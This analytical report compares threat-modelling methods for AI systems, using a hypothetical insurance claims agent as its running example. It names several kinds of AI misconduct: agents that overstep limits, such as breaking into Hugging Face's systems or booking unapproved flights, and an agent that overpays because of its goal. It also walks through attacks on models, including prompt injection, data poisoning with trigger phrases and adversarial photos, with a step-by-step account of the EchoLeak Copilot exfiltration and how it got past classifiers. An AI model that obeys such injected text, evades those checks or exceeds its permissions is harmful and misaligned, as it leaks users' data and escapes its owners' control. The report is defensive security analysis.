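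### Two critics with methods of their own

In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, a Cloud Security Alliance post, Huang (2025) finds gaps in all six methods. According to him, STRIDE's scope is too narrow for adversarial machine learning and data poisoning, and PASTA does not focus specifically on adversarial attacks, model extraction or autonomous decisions. LINDDUN omits poisoning and extraction, and OCTAVE is too high-level for adversarial examples. In his view, Trike models an agent's surroundings but not its internal weaknesses, and VAST needs to be better suited to non-deterministic agents.

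Huang asserts these gaps without testing them, in a post that proposes his own framework, MAESTRO, to fill them. Most of his criticisms are that a method lacks *specific guidance* on an attack, which is a weaker claim than saying the method can't cover it. The test cases support him on the altered photo and on autonomous decisions, but only partly on poisoning, because both OCTAVE and Trike can lead an analyst to it.

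Huang seems to go too far in his list of gaps common to all the methods. He includes supply-chain security, such as compromised pretrained models, but Allegro's list of containers would probably lead the insurer to ask where its original model came from. He also includes the difficulty of auditing an agent's behaviour, but STRIDE's repudiation question led to a log for that purpose. He is more convincing about interactions between agents, which none of the six methods covers specifically. For instance, two pricing agents could push up prices together, or agents competing for the same resources could produce a result that nobody intended.

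Beyer (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from outside AI in *TRACE*. He developed his method in security work on Web3 systems (services built on blockchains), where several people often have to approve a transaction. In his account, older methods assume that a system has a perimeter, that one organisation owns it, and that an action is safe if its permission checks pass. He separates *authorisation* (permission for a particular action) from *authority* (everything an actor could cause with its permissions).

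The claims agent has authorisation to order a payment of €480, but its authority over a year of 10,000 payments extends to €5 million.

Beyer also criticises the older methods for treating each actor separately, which hides the risk of collusion. Suppose a claimant files weak claims that contain a marker phrase, and a friend at the labelling contractor marks the payments on them as good decisions. Because the claimant has no access to the labels and the labeller has no claims of their own, a team that examines each alone could easily underestimate both. The five parties (claimant, claims officer, agent, contractor and model supplier) form only ten pairs, so the insurer could check every pair by hand.

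Two models can cause a similar problem without any conspiracy. Suppose the insurer has a second model check each photo, and each model misses a share *p* of the altered ones. If ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With *p* at 10%, 1% of the altered photos get past both models if there is no correlation, and 5.5% do if the correlation is 0.5. Two models that started from the same original weights could well make many of the same mistakes, so Beyer's question of whether two "independent" vendors really are independent applies to models too.

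Beyer's claim that no mainstream method models combinations of actors is slightly too strong. In his comparison of nine existing methods, he gives attack trees partial credit for collusion, and both PASTA and Trike use attack trees. An analyst can put the claimant and the labeller on two branches that must both succeed, but has to think of the pair first. Beyer also gives OCTAVE no credit for supply chains, which seems harsh given what its containers reveal about them. He awarded all the marks himself and gave TRACE full marks on every criterion. He acknowledges that support for TRACE comes from professional practice, not from any controlled study.

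TRACE's most useful idea for the claims assistant is the *invariant*, a property that must remain true. The insurer could write "every payment matches damage that justifies it", and all four test cases would violate it, including the one with no attacker, so each would belong in the analysis. But TRACE then uses STRIDE to look for threats, so an analyst who had never heard of adversarial examples could still miss the altered photo.

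### Are new categories needed?

The opposing view is that the old methods have enough categories, but their users don't know enough about attacks. SQL injection is a good precedent, because STRIDE has no heading for it either and analysts learnt about it elsewhere. They can treat prompt injection the same way. The claimant's text alters what the agent takes as its instructions, which is tampering, and it makes the agent do something the claimant has no authority to do, which is elevation of privilege. On this view, a team should keep its short, familiar list and update its knowledge of attacks instead of learning a new method every time researchers publish one.

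Several practitioners already apply STRIDE to attacks on AI models. AI Village's *Threat Modeling LLM Applications* applies it at the boundary between a language model and the outside world, and lists prompt injection as the first weakness there. Sophos' *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems* puts adversarial examples and poisoned datasets under tampering. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) keeps all six categories but widens tampering to include statistical contamination of training data.

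Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* argues that "AI doesn't break STRIDE. It breaks the idea that systems have fixed roles." The security firm's example is an agent that books business travel. While the agent only looks things up in an internal database, the threats are materially the same as for an ordinary program. A later version can write to the database of travel approvals, and Bishop Fox classifies this excessive access as a tampering threat.

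The same article supports the argument less than that slogan suggests. Bishop Fox also writes that STRIDE "breaks down" for agents, because an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. STRIDE's own table weakens that objection. It already assigns all six kinds of threat to a process, so the extra roles would add no new category. However, an analyst who treats the agent as an actor will consider what the agent might do to the company as well as what others might do to the agent.

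Bishop Fox also uses MAESTRO, not STRIDE, for the threats that matter most here. These include a vendor's response that contains injected instructions and, with no attacker involved, an agent that books next year's flight because it is cheaper.

Shostack, probably the best-known advocate of STRIDE, takes a middle position. In *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he writes that teams can extend their use of structures like STRIDE to AI, and he recommends two outside catalogues to learn about the attacks. In the 2026 white paper, he maintains that STRIDE applies to the whole system and that data-flow diagrams can show an LLM without being extended, but the paper's purpose is to offer a separate list of eight threats for the LLM parts. He explains in *Why PHANTOM-B?* that generative AI has behaviours that traditional threat models "weren't designed to catch".

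The argument depends on the difference between threats a method helps analysts find and threats it only lets them record. Sophos lists prompt injection under both spoofing and tampering, and the analysis of the claims assistant reached it through elevation of privilege. An attack that fits three of STRIDE's six headings is easy to classify, but the headings can't have helped analysts much in finding it.

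Shostack would probably reply that it doesn't matter which category a threat goes in. He intends the entries in his new list as prompts rather than categories, and warns that a team may have trouble deciding where a threat belongs. O'Reilly's *STRIDE*, a chapter from his 2014 book, describes STRIDE as "more like an elicitation technique", for people who already understand the framework. That is a fair defence, but it means the method should get credit only for the threats it helps people find.

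Structure does help, and knowledge alone isn't enough. Shostack recalled in 2007 that Microsoft used to have developers brainstorm about threats and found that this worked much better with some structure. In another post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he admits that without a structure he misses threats and leans towards attacks he has seen recently or enjoys solving. An expert who has just read about prompt injection might look for nothing else. Going through the diagram element by element would at least make them consider the fine-tuning job.

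Shostack (2014) already included adversarial machine learning in *Experimental Approaches*, another chapter of the same book, but separately from STRIDE.

The coverage table supports the opposing view for attacks. Ten of its 24 verdicts are *recordable*, where the analyst needs only to know about the threat. Nine are *outside*, but four of those belong to LINDDUN, which isn't meant for wrong payments, and four of the other five concern the case with no attacker. An analyst could know that agents sometimes pay too readily and still find no STRIDE category for that behaviour. Better knowledge of attacks would fill most of the gaps in the first three columns, but filling those in the fourth requires a wider definition of a threat.

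### EchoLeak

These arguments apply to a real flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's e-mails, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could use Copilot to steal that information by sending an employee one e-mail. They told Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised a fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

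Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the discoverers' own account. In outline, the attack had four steps:

1. The attacker sent an e-mail that contained instructions for Copilot. Microsoft had a classifier to catch such messages, but these instructions looked as if they were for the human recipient.
2. The employee later asked Copilot about some ordinary matter. Copilot retrieved the attacker's e-mail along with internal material.
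3. The model followed the instructions and picked out sensitive information from the rest of the material.
4. Copilot's answer included a web address that contained the information, and the employee's browser contacted it automatically. Microsoft had defences against outside links and unapproved sites, but the attack got round both.

The employee didn't have to click on anything. Aim Labs demonstrated the attack itself, and Microsoft confirmed that it had affected no customers.

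Each of the six methods would have given an analyst reason to question at least one step. These are the author's interpretations, like the verdicts on the claims assistant, and such questions are much easier to write in hindsight.

| Method | Step | Question for the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 1 and 4 | Could an e-mail make Copilot do something its sender can't? Could data leave through the browser? |
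| LINDDUN | 2 | Does Copilot need all this personal data to answer the question? |
| PASTA | 1 | Can a tester get instructions past the classifier? |
| OCTAVE | 2 | What sensitive information does Copilot hold while it answers, and who else can add material there? |
| Trike | 3 | How could an outside sender read an internal document? |
| VAST | 4 | Which outside sites can the page contact? |

The methods do much better on EchoLeak than on the test cases because EchoLeak ends in a conventional security failure, in which an attacker obtains confidential information. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, a copy of the public record of the flaw, labels it "Information Disclosure" and lists the underlying weakness as a form of injection.

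Asking the right questions might still not have prevented the attack. Microsoft knew about prompt injection, since it had built a classifier against it, and it also had defences at step 4. A team that went through the table could have written a reasonable control next to almost every question and closed the analysis. Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, so the general pattern wasn't new either. The case therefore suggests that teams lack more than knowledge. The third assumption contributed more to the failure, because each control covered one place and the attack went through all of them.

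PASTA would probably have had the best chance, because its attack trees can represent the whole sequence and its testers try to carry it out. Trike's question is the simplest and gets closest to what Ravia considers the central fault, that an external e-mail could direct the model to internal information. He compares this with a low-privilege program using a more powerful one to reach protected data, which is the confused deputy again. Ravia's firm offers a product against such attacks, so his claim that existing safeguards don't stop them needs some caution.

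Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published in June, records another information disclosure flaw in Copilot and attributes it to command injection, which allowed an unauthorised attacker to obtain information over a network. Microsoft doesn't specify that a language model followed hidden instructions, so the record is only weak evidence that the same kind of flaw recurred.

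### When the agent is the intruder

EchoLeak had a human attacker, but an AI system can also be the attacker. OpenAI says that in July 2026, agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Bishop Fox reports that some organisations now start by assuming that their own agents are insider threats. Trike suits this approach best, because the agent can have its own row.

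The team would also have to list assets that belong to other people. OCTAVE and PASTA start from the organisation's own interests, so a team using either could easily overlook harm to a stranger's computers unless it expected to pay for the damage. LINDDUN is the only one of the six methods that starts from harm to people outside the company, and it considers only harm to their privacy.

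## Do the versions made for AI systems close the gaps?

Several groups have adapted threat modelling to AI in different ways. Some add the parts of a machine-learning system to the diagram, some rewrite the categories, some supply lists of known attacks, and one replaces the whole framework. The better ones would help the insurer find the poisoning, the altered photo and the injected instruction. Most still offer little help with the agent that pays too readily, although one of the older ones handles it rather well.

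### Adding the model's parts to the diagram

In *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, Mauri and Damiani (2022) set out STRIDE-AI, a method they first presented in 2021. The analyst starts by listing the assets a machine-learning system produces or uses at each stage of its life. These fall into six groups: data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts. The data group separates raw data, cleaned data, labelled data and validation data (examples that help engineers decide when to stop training). The diagram of the claims assistant shows all of these as a single store of closed claims.

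The analyst then applies failure mode and effects analysis, a technique that began in the military and spread to aerospace and other manufacturing. It has four steps:

1. List what each asset is supposed to do. The claims agent should pay justified small claims and refer doubtful ones.
2. Note what each function depends on. Good decisions depend on weights trained on honest claims.
3. Work out how the asset could fail, with causes and effects. The agent could pay claims that it should refer.
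4. Match each failure to a STRIDE threat.

In step 3, before any mention of an attacker or a broken permission, the analyst answers questions such as "In what way could the asset fail to perform its intended function?" Mauri and Damiani state that a failure can come from the system's own design. An analyst who had not considered overpayment would probably find it at this step.

Step 4 is less satisfactory. Mauri and Damiani redefine STRIDE's six security properties to fit a model, and availability now implies that the model's output serves its intended purpose. The overpaying agent breaks that condition, so it counts as a denial of service, an odd name because the agent pays nearly everybody. The team next works out how each threat could happen, usually by drawing an attacker's options as a tree, and could easily drop the overpayments at that stage.

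The new definition of confidentiality is more useful. Let *F* be a model trained on a set of examples *f*. Take one example *e* out of the set, put a random example *r* in its place, and train a second model *F′* on the result:

f′ = f − {e} + {r}

The training set is confidential if, for every example *e*, an observer learns the same about *e* from watching *F* as from watching *F′*. A thief who copies the closed claims would violate ordinary confidentiality. Under this definition, membership inference is also a violation, even though nobody has opened the file. Most useful models could not meet this standard if it were taken literally, because nearly every training example affects a model a little.

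Mauri and Damiani tried their method on a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants. A card at each plant signs the sensor readings and sends them to the energy company, which labels the training examples and passes them to a separate platform for training. An attacker could tamper with this data by adding false readings or flipping the labels on real ones. The signature stops the false readings but not the flipped labels, because the company adds the labels after the card has signed. A hurried team could easily have missed this because the data is signed. The example is only a demonstration, though, since no second team analysed the system with ordinary STRIDE for comparison.

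ThreatFinderAI, the tool in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024), also starts from AI-related assets. It then guides the analyst through threats and countermeasures to an estimate of the remaining risk.

### Rewriting the six letters

A second, unrelated method called *STRIDE-AI* appeared in 2026. In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), Shostack + Friends had asked for AI threat models to have names and version numbers so that people could discuss them precisely, and the shared name is a good example of why this is needed. The newer STRIDE-AI gives each of the six letters a meaning specific to AI. The examples below are from the claims assistant.

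| STRIDE category | New meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A fake claims website poses as the insurer's agent and collects customers' letters |
| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | A fraudster's marked claims enter the training set |
| Repudiation | Loss of provenance | Nobody can trace a payment to the version of the model that ordered it |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Someone reconstructs a past claim from the agent's answers |
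| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | An attachment takes the model as long as possible to process |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A letter makes the agent ignore its instructions |

The analyst marks "probabilistic trust boundaries" on the data-flow diagram, presumably the places where the rest of the system relies on a model's variable output. At each boundary, the analyst goes through the six new meanings, draws attack trees, and chooses countermeasures by risk score. The score is likelihood times impact, each rated from 1 to 5, and a score of 20 or more counts as critical.

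Under these headings poisoning becomes *prompted*, because it is now listed by name under tampering. But the new meanings are narrower. An engineer reading a neighbour's burglary claim is information disclosure but involves no model inversion, so the team still needs the original categories for the ordinary software. The method also does not yet cover adversarial attacks through images, such as the altered photo.

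*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps STRIDE's six categories unchanged and adds a seventh, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. These include prompt injection, unsafe use of tools, "context poisoning" (corrupting what the agent remembers) and "reasoning subversion". If an analyst applied the new category only to the claims agent, the 67 STRIDE questions would become 68.

That one extra question would be worth asking, but the letter A adds little to it. Asking "Could there be an attack specific to agents here?" helps only someone who has the list of such attacks. The list also covers only attacks, so it doesn't help with an agent that overpays when nobody has attacked it.

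### Lists of known attacks

If most of the benefit comes from the list of AI threats, a team could keep its old method and add only the list. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the US, maintains ATLAS, the best-known such list. According to Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021), ATLAS grew out of a threat matrix that MITRE and Microsoft jointly released, along with case studies of attacks on working systems.

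*ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) counts 58 techniques in ATLAS under 14 tactics. A tactic is the attacker's goal at that point, such as getting into the system or taking data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The paper lists prompt injection under four tactics: getting in, staying in, avoiding defences and gaining privileges. For the claims assistant, this would encourage the analyst to consider what an injection could do after the first €480, such as leaving instructions in a closed claim that the agent reads again later.

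OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications is shorter and ranks weaknesses. The 2025 edition lists prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, supply-chain vulnerabilities, data and model poisoning, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, vector and embedding weaknesses, misinformation, and unbounded consumption. Excessive agency means giving a model more power to act than is safe. Unbounded consumption includes attacks that run up the owner's computing bill.

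An older edition, which Jedrzejewski and colleagues use, had entries for model theft, insecure plug-ins and overreliance on the model's answers. None of these names appears in the 2025 list, so a team that starts from the 2025 list might never consider overreliance. A checklist based on the older edition would have no entry for system prompt leakage. Teams that use these lists therefore need to track changes between editions and keep their checklists up to date.

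Neither list is a complete method. The 2026 *STRIDE-AI* paper makes the fair criticism that ATLAS has no steps for carrying out an assessment and that the OWASP list doesn't cover a system's whole life cycle. ATLAS also catalogues what adversaries do, so failures without an adversary don't fit naturally into it.

ThreMoLIA is a plan for turning such lists into threat models automatically. Software would collect design documents, diagrams and old threat models, retrieve the passages relevant to the system, and put them in a prompt for an LLM, which would write the threat model. A separate component would check the threat model and give it a "health score". When a team added a component to the design, the software would write a new version of the threat model for people to review.

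The check would partly involve comparing two outputs to see whether they are consistent. For example, adding a new attachment reader to the claims assistant shouldn't remove existing threats to the payment service from the output. This is a sensible test when nobody knows the correct answer, but Jedrzejewski and colleagues had not yet built it. Their only trial was a single session in which they gave ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo a description of a simple application. Its replies mentioned ATLAS and the OWASP list and included a question about which to use. The researchers considered this encouraging, but they don't report how many threats were found or missed.

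### Microsoft's guidance since 2019

Microsoft had already published a set of questions in 2019 that would do a good deal for the claims assistant. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, advise teams to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and its supplier. They intended the document to help security engineers and data scientists talk to each other, since few people have both sets of skills. Four of their questions, reworded here, apply directly:

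- *Does the model train on material from users?* It does, every month.
- *Who can contribute to the training data?* Claimants can, through their letters, and so can the contractor who corrects the labels.
- *How would the team notice outputs that are wrong but cause no error?* At present it wouldn't notice a payment for an altered photo, or one that the agent should have referred.
- *Could the team return to an earlier model and retrain without the contaminated examples?* Only if it keeps the old weights and can trace each example to its source.

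An analyst who had never heard of data poisoning would very likely think of it after the first two questions. The third question points towards the altered photo and the overpayments, but it is about detection, and the analyst still has to work out what could go wrong.

The same guidance pairs each attack with a conventional security problem. Marshall and colleagues compare altering an input to get a chosen result to remote elevation of privilege, because the attacker now controls the model. They compare targeted poisoning to a compromised computer that gives an intruder lasting access. They class membership inference as a privacy issue for a different team to handle. An insurer that gave the guidance only to its security staff might therefore leave that attack to colleagues who had never seen the document.

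Microsoft's later post on risk in AI systems goes further by treating user trust and the integrity of an agent's actions as assets, alongside databases and passwords, and by covering accidents as well as attacks. One such accident is overreliance, where people accept wrong answers because the system makes errors hard to spot. The post also recommends setting "never do" boundaries. For the insurer, one could be that the agent never pays a claim it has marked as doubtful. The post's companion page of Microsoft practices recommends giving agents only the tool access they need and requiring confirmation for high-risk actions.

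In the post, Microsoft also rejects the usual PASTA practice of multiplying likelihood by impact for systems that operate on a massive scale, because a one-in-a-million failure may happen thousands of times a day worldwide. Microsoft instead sets priority by impact and uses likelihood to choose the response, such as human review for rare failures and automatic controls for frequent ones. This makes sense for Microsoft, but the insurer, with 10,000 payments a year, would see a one-in-a-million failure about once a century, so it can keep multiplying likelihood by impact.

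### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang's MAESTRO changes the frame itself. The analyst sorts the system into seven layers and goes through a separate list of threats for each one. The lists contain 50 threats, and a further five span several layers. Here is how the claims assistant could fit:

| Layer | In the claims assistant | A threat from the lists |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Claimants, claims officers, payment service | Someone manipulates the agent into misusing its tools |
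| 6. Security and compliance | A second model that screens photos, if the insurer adds one | An attacker evades the screening |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs and test claims | Someone biases the tests so that a bad version passes |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Rented computers, the agent's server | An intruder moves from one machine to another |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The program that runs the model and its tools | A software library contains malicious code |
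| 2. Data operations | Customer records, closed claims | Someone poisons the training data |
| 1. Foundation models | Original model, fine-tuned weights | An altered input fools the model |

After examining each layer separately, the analyst looks for threats that cross between layers, assesses the risks, plans countermeasures and monitors the running system. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure (layer 4) and plants false data in the agent's store (layer 2), which corrupts the next version of the model (layer 1). The fraudster's route to the weights is similar, but he doesn't need to break in because the agent files his claims for him. Nothing in STRIDE prompts the analyst to follow that route from end to end.

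On the four test cases, MAESTRO does better than any of the six older methods, but not much better than all of them together.

| Test case | Best of the six | MAESTRO | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Prompted | Prompted | Data poisoning, layers 1 and 2 |
| Altered photo | Recordable | Prompted | Adversarial examples, layer 1 |
| Injected instruction | Prompted | Prompted | Agent tool misuse, layer 7 |
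| No attacker | Recordable | Recordable | Goal misalignment, across layers |

The photo is a clear gain. The injected instruction is a slightly less certain gain than it looks, because none of the seven lists includes prompt injection by name. It appears later in Huang's post, as a threat to chatbots with few constraints. But an analyst who considers how someone could manipulate the claims agent into misusing the payment tool should soon think of the attachment.

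The remaining gap is the case with no attacker. Huang discusses agents whose goals drift from what their owners intended, but his examples involve a corrupted trading agent, poisoned data or an attacker who changes the goal. The insurer's agent has the goal the company gave it, which is to close cases fast. An analyst who already suspects that goal can record the problem as misalignment, as Bishop Fox did with its flight-booking agent. The lists alone probably wouldn't lead an analyst to suspect it, but Mauri and Damiani's failure questions, which are three years older, would.

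MAESTRO is rated *prompted* for the photo because its lists name adversarial examples. The lists won't help analysts find new attacks that aren't on them. Questions about who supplies the data, or how a component could fail at its job, should stay useful for longer.

The insurer could also find the first three threats without learning how to stop them. Huang recommends sanitising and validating training data to guard against a hidden trigger, but this is difficult when the trigger looks like part of an honest claim.

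### Three methods on one working system

The most informative comparison so far used a system that a company had actually built. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, began with a literature search in June 2025. It returned 337 papers. Titles and abstracts narrowed these to 137, and full texts to eight. The researchers wanted methods that suited generative AI and that someone had validated in a case study, but they had to relax the second condition to end up with three:

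- *AIaaS* (for AI as a service) groups assets under data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE-based threats for each.
- *ADMIn* lists attacks on the dataset, the model and the input.
- *ThreatFinderAI* adds assets such as prompts and pretrained models to the diagram, and its software draws on ATLAS and OWASP's AI Exchange, a larger collection of AI threats.

The system, which belonged to a small or medium-sized German company, reads customers' e-mails and PDF attachments and produces market reports for them. Its diagram has 10 processes, seven data stores, 27 data flows and two external entities. The researchers applied each method to the four processes that use generative AI and to the flows in and out of them, then compared the threats they found with the 2025 OWASP list.

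| OWASP category | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply-chain vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
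| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AIaaS, the method built on STRIDE, reached three of the nine applicable categories, and the other two methods reached four. AIaaS missed prompt injection in a system whose main job is to read strangers' e-mails. None of the three methods led to the supply chain, although the company rents its language model from an outside provider. OCTAVE's 2007 list of containers would probably have led a team to that provider.

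Excessive agency and misinformation, the two categories closest to the insurer's remaining problem, are also missing. The first would cover an agent with too much freedom to pay, and the second would cover a model that is simply wrong. Methods designed for generative AI still mostly describe what an outsider can do to the model.

The table depends on how the researchers matched threats to categories. They gave AIaaS credit for poisoning, although it names only model poisoning and an analyst would have to record data poisoning as tampering. They gave it no credit for prompt injection, although it includes evasion attacks that manipulate outside input to bypass the intended processing. Both decisions are defensible, but another team could have decided the opposite. Some of the "Yes" entries are only *recordable*, in the terms used for the claims assistant.

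Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also use "poisoning" more broadly, to include malicious data that enters an LLM's workflow while it is running. The company doesn't train its own models, so we can't tell from its system whether the methods would find a fraudster who influences a monthly fine-tuning job.

Seven of the company's developers then rated the methods on a six-point scale for seven qualities, such as how well they found important threats and how much effort they would take. ThreatFinderAI came first on all seven. ADMIn scored lower than AIaaS on most, possibly because one of its three headings concerns models and the company has none of its own. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people as well as technology. Several developers had learnt something, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". The developers said they would need templates, short training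 sessions and a link to their ticketing system before adopting any of the methods.

These ratings are weak evidence that the methods are easy or effective in use. The developers didn't apply any of the methods. They read a report that described the methods and their results, including the comparison with the OWASP list, so they knew which methods had covered more before rating them. Seven people from one team is also a very small sample, as Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues acknowledge.

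The coverage results are more reliable because they come from real use of the methods, though on only one system. The study also can't be used to rank the newer methods, because it didn't include them. ASTRIDE and the 2026 STRIDE-AI appeared after the search, and the selection rules excluded MAESTRO because it was a blog post. The researchers also didn't count how many individual threats each method missed, so there is no recall figure to compare with those for ordinary STRIDE.

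### Evidence about methods, attacks and fixes

Other evaluations report more impressive results, but they often measure something other than whether a method finds threats.

The 2026 paper *STRIDE-AI* is the clearest case. Its main result is that the share of attacks that succeeded against a chatbot fell from 80% to 15% after two changes. The chatbot was built for a fictional company on the small model Llama-3-8b and ran in a sandbox, where it could retrieve documents and read customers' e-mails. The researchers wrote 50 hostile prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each three times. Two reviewers judged the 150 responses. The researchers then removed markup from retrieved documents, put clear labels around each e-mail to mark it as only data, and tested again.

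This is evidence that the two fixes worked against those attacks. We can infer very little from it about the threat-modelling method, because many teams would have tried the same fixes after reading an article on prompt injection, and there was no comparison team working without STRIDE-AI. The starting rate was also very high, so there was a lot of room for improvement. The researchers don't report a second round of attacks tailored to the new defences, like the attacks Tramèr and colleagues used.

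The figures are approximate. With 30 runs per category, a success rate of 85% would mean 25.5 successful attacks, so the researchers must have rounded. For injections through retrieved documents, the rate fell from 75% to 10%. If the insurer's agent had that lower rate, its 2,000 injected e-mails a year would still cost €96,000, more than the junk floods. The remaining risk is "medium" on STRIDE-AI's scale.

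Bandara and colleagues do try to measure how well ASTRIDE finds threats. In their software, several image-interpreting models analyse the architecture diagram separately, and another LLM combines their results. They trained the image models on two thirds of about 1,200 synthetic diagrams and kept a sixth for testing. Before training, one model found only prompt injection in an example diagram. Afterwards it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use, and suggested a remedy for each.

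The models had been trained on hundreds of diagrams with threats of this kind marked on them, so it isn't surprising that they reported more of them. Judging their accuracy requires precision (the share of reported threats that are correct) and recall (the share of actual threats that are reported), but Bandara and colleagues give neither. They do report that the error on diagrams held back from training was up to three times the error on the training diagrams. They take this as a sign of overfitting, which means that a model has learnt its examples too closely and will do worse on new ones. Their claim that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy" of threat identification goes well beyond these results.

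Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, tested whether threats from a MAESTRO analysis could really happen. They built an agent that monitors a computer network and listed ten threats to it. Each threat got a risk score

R = P × I × E

where P is likelihood, I is impact and E is how easy the threat is to exploit, each from 1 to 3. Exhausting the agent's resources got the maximum of 27.

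They then carried out two attacks. In the first, they flooded the network with recorded attack traffic at 10,000 packets a second. The time between the agent's dashboard updates rose from the usual seven or eight seconds to more than 13, though the paper gives inconsistent figures for the delay. In the second, they added 20 false reports of serious incidents to the agent's history file. This made the agent record traffic for much longer, and the very large files slowed its detection of real attacks.

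Both attacks worked, so the threats were real, but a competent STRIDE team would probably have found them too, since a flood and an edited file are textbook examples of denial of service and tampering. The study didn't include such a team for comparison. Zambare and colleagues also propose defences at every layer, including isolating the agent's memory, but didn't test any of them.

Their experiment exposed a problem with their own scores. They had rated poisoning of the agent's knowledge as hard to exploit (E = 1), for a total of 9, and ranked it joint last. They then carried out the attack by editing one file and described it as "low-effort, high-impact". With E at 3, it would have scored 27 and tied for first place. The paper's two tables assigning the ten threats to layers also differ on four of them. Different teams will probably disagree more often, although this matters little as long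 as somebody writes the threat down.

A code scanner called TITO now also uses MAESTRO. In a Cloud Security Alliance article, the scanner's builder and Huang describe running it on a typical agent with access to files, a database and a command line. In about three seconds it found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats, and it traced a path from a user's message through the model to the agent's tools. It can also report only the threats that a particular code change introduces. This would help an insurer whose agent changes every week, if the prompt is stored with the code. However, a scanner that looks for attack paths would be unlikely to flag a new sentence in the prompt about giving customers the benefit of the doubt.

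TITO covers only the lowest three of the seven layers in depth, because the rest depend on things that code doesn't show. The article doesn't compare the nine threats with an independent list, so readers can't tell whether they are most of the threats or a small part of them. The underlying problem, according to Jedrzejewski and colleagues, is that researchers have no agreed benchmark for the quality of a threat model. They plan to assemble one from measures in earlier studies, have security specialists review it, and then compare ThreMoLIA with the tools their industrial partner already uses.

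## Which method, or which combination, suits which AI project?

Without an agreed benchmark, nobody can say which method finds the most threats in an AI system. A company can still choose sensibly, because the six methods suit different jobs.

| Job | Method | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a first threat model with plenty of guidance | STRIDE | Several trials, in which teams missed between half and about two thirds of the threats | Long lists and no ranking |
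| Protecting people's privacy | LINDDUN | Studies by its developers and a small case study of LINDDUN GO | Several hours for the cards, longer for the full method |
| Keeping up with frequent changes in many teams | VAST | The vendor's claims | A commercial product |
| Finding assets and the outside parties that hold them | OCTAVE Allegro | Its developers' experience of teaching it | Several days for a team's first asset |
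| Setting an agent's permissions | Trike's matrix | No trials | Hard to follow beyond about a dozen actors and assets |
| Ranking threats by business impact | PASTA | One small trial of a related method | Seven stages, and senior managers' time |

STRIDE suits a team that is new to threat modelling because training material and experienced people are easy to find. To make up for STRIDE's low recall, a company could have two groups analyse the system separately. If each group found 36% of the threats, as in the first student trial, and their findings were independent, together they would find 59%. The real gain would be smaller, since both groups would notice the obvious threats.

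LINDDUN is clearly the best of the six methods for privacy. A team can skip it if the system handles no personal data, but should check the training data, prompts and logs first.

The case for VAST depends on the size of the company. A single team gets most of the benefit from review triggers alone, which need no commercial product. A company with a hundred teams has more reason to pay for one, because somebody has to keep all the teams' diagrams and threat lists consistent. Such a company should first try the product on one AI system and compare the result with a manual analysis.

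Teams can usefully borrow OCTAVE Allegro's asset profiles and container lists without its scoring, and Trike's matrix without its risk ratings. These belong at the start of a project, because an analyst is unlikely to examine a supplier or a permission that nobody has written down.

The choice between PASTA and OCTAVE for ranking risks depends on what the company has to decide. In *PASTA vs. Other Threat Modeling Methodologies*, UcedaVélez suggests using OCTAVE to identify payment data as critical to the organisation, then PASTA to examine the payment application and the outside services it uses. He co-created PASTA and sells a platform for it, but this division of work is sensible. An insurer could use OCTAVE to decide whether its claims system or its payroll needs attention first, and PASTA to decide which weakness in the claims assistant to fix first, provided it can estimate how often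 each attack would succeed.

### Why the published comparisons disagree

Published comparisons of the methods conflict, sometimes even within the same institution. The Software Engineering Institute published two in 2018. In July, Shevchenko and colleagues listed the features of 12 methods. In September, *Threat Modeling for Cyber-Physical System-of-Systems* (Shevchenko, Frye and Woody, 2018) rated the same 12 for systems that combine software with machinery, such as railways and power plants.

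| Method | July 2018 | September 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Easy to use | Medium ease of use |
| VAST | Little public documentation | Very good documentation |
| Trike | Vague, insufficient documentation | Good documentation for version 1 |
| OCTAVE | Vague documentation; can work in agile projects | Good documentation; fits no development cycle well |

Shevchenko and Woody worked on both reports, and the later one drew on the earlier one's findings. The methods probably changed little in two months, so the ratings are better treated as impressions than as measurements. The September report also rates the time and effort for all six methods as "high", which doesn't help a team with only two days choose between them.

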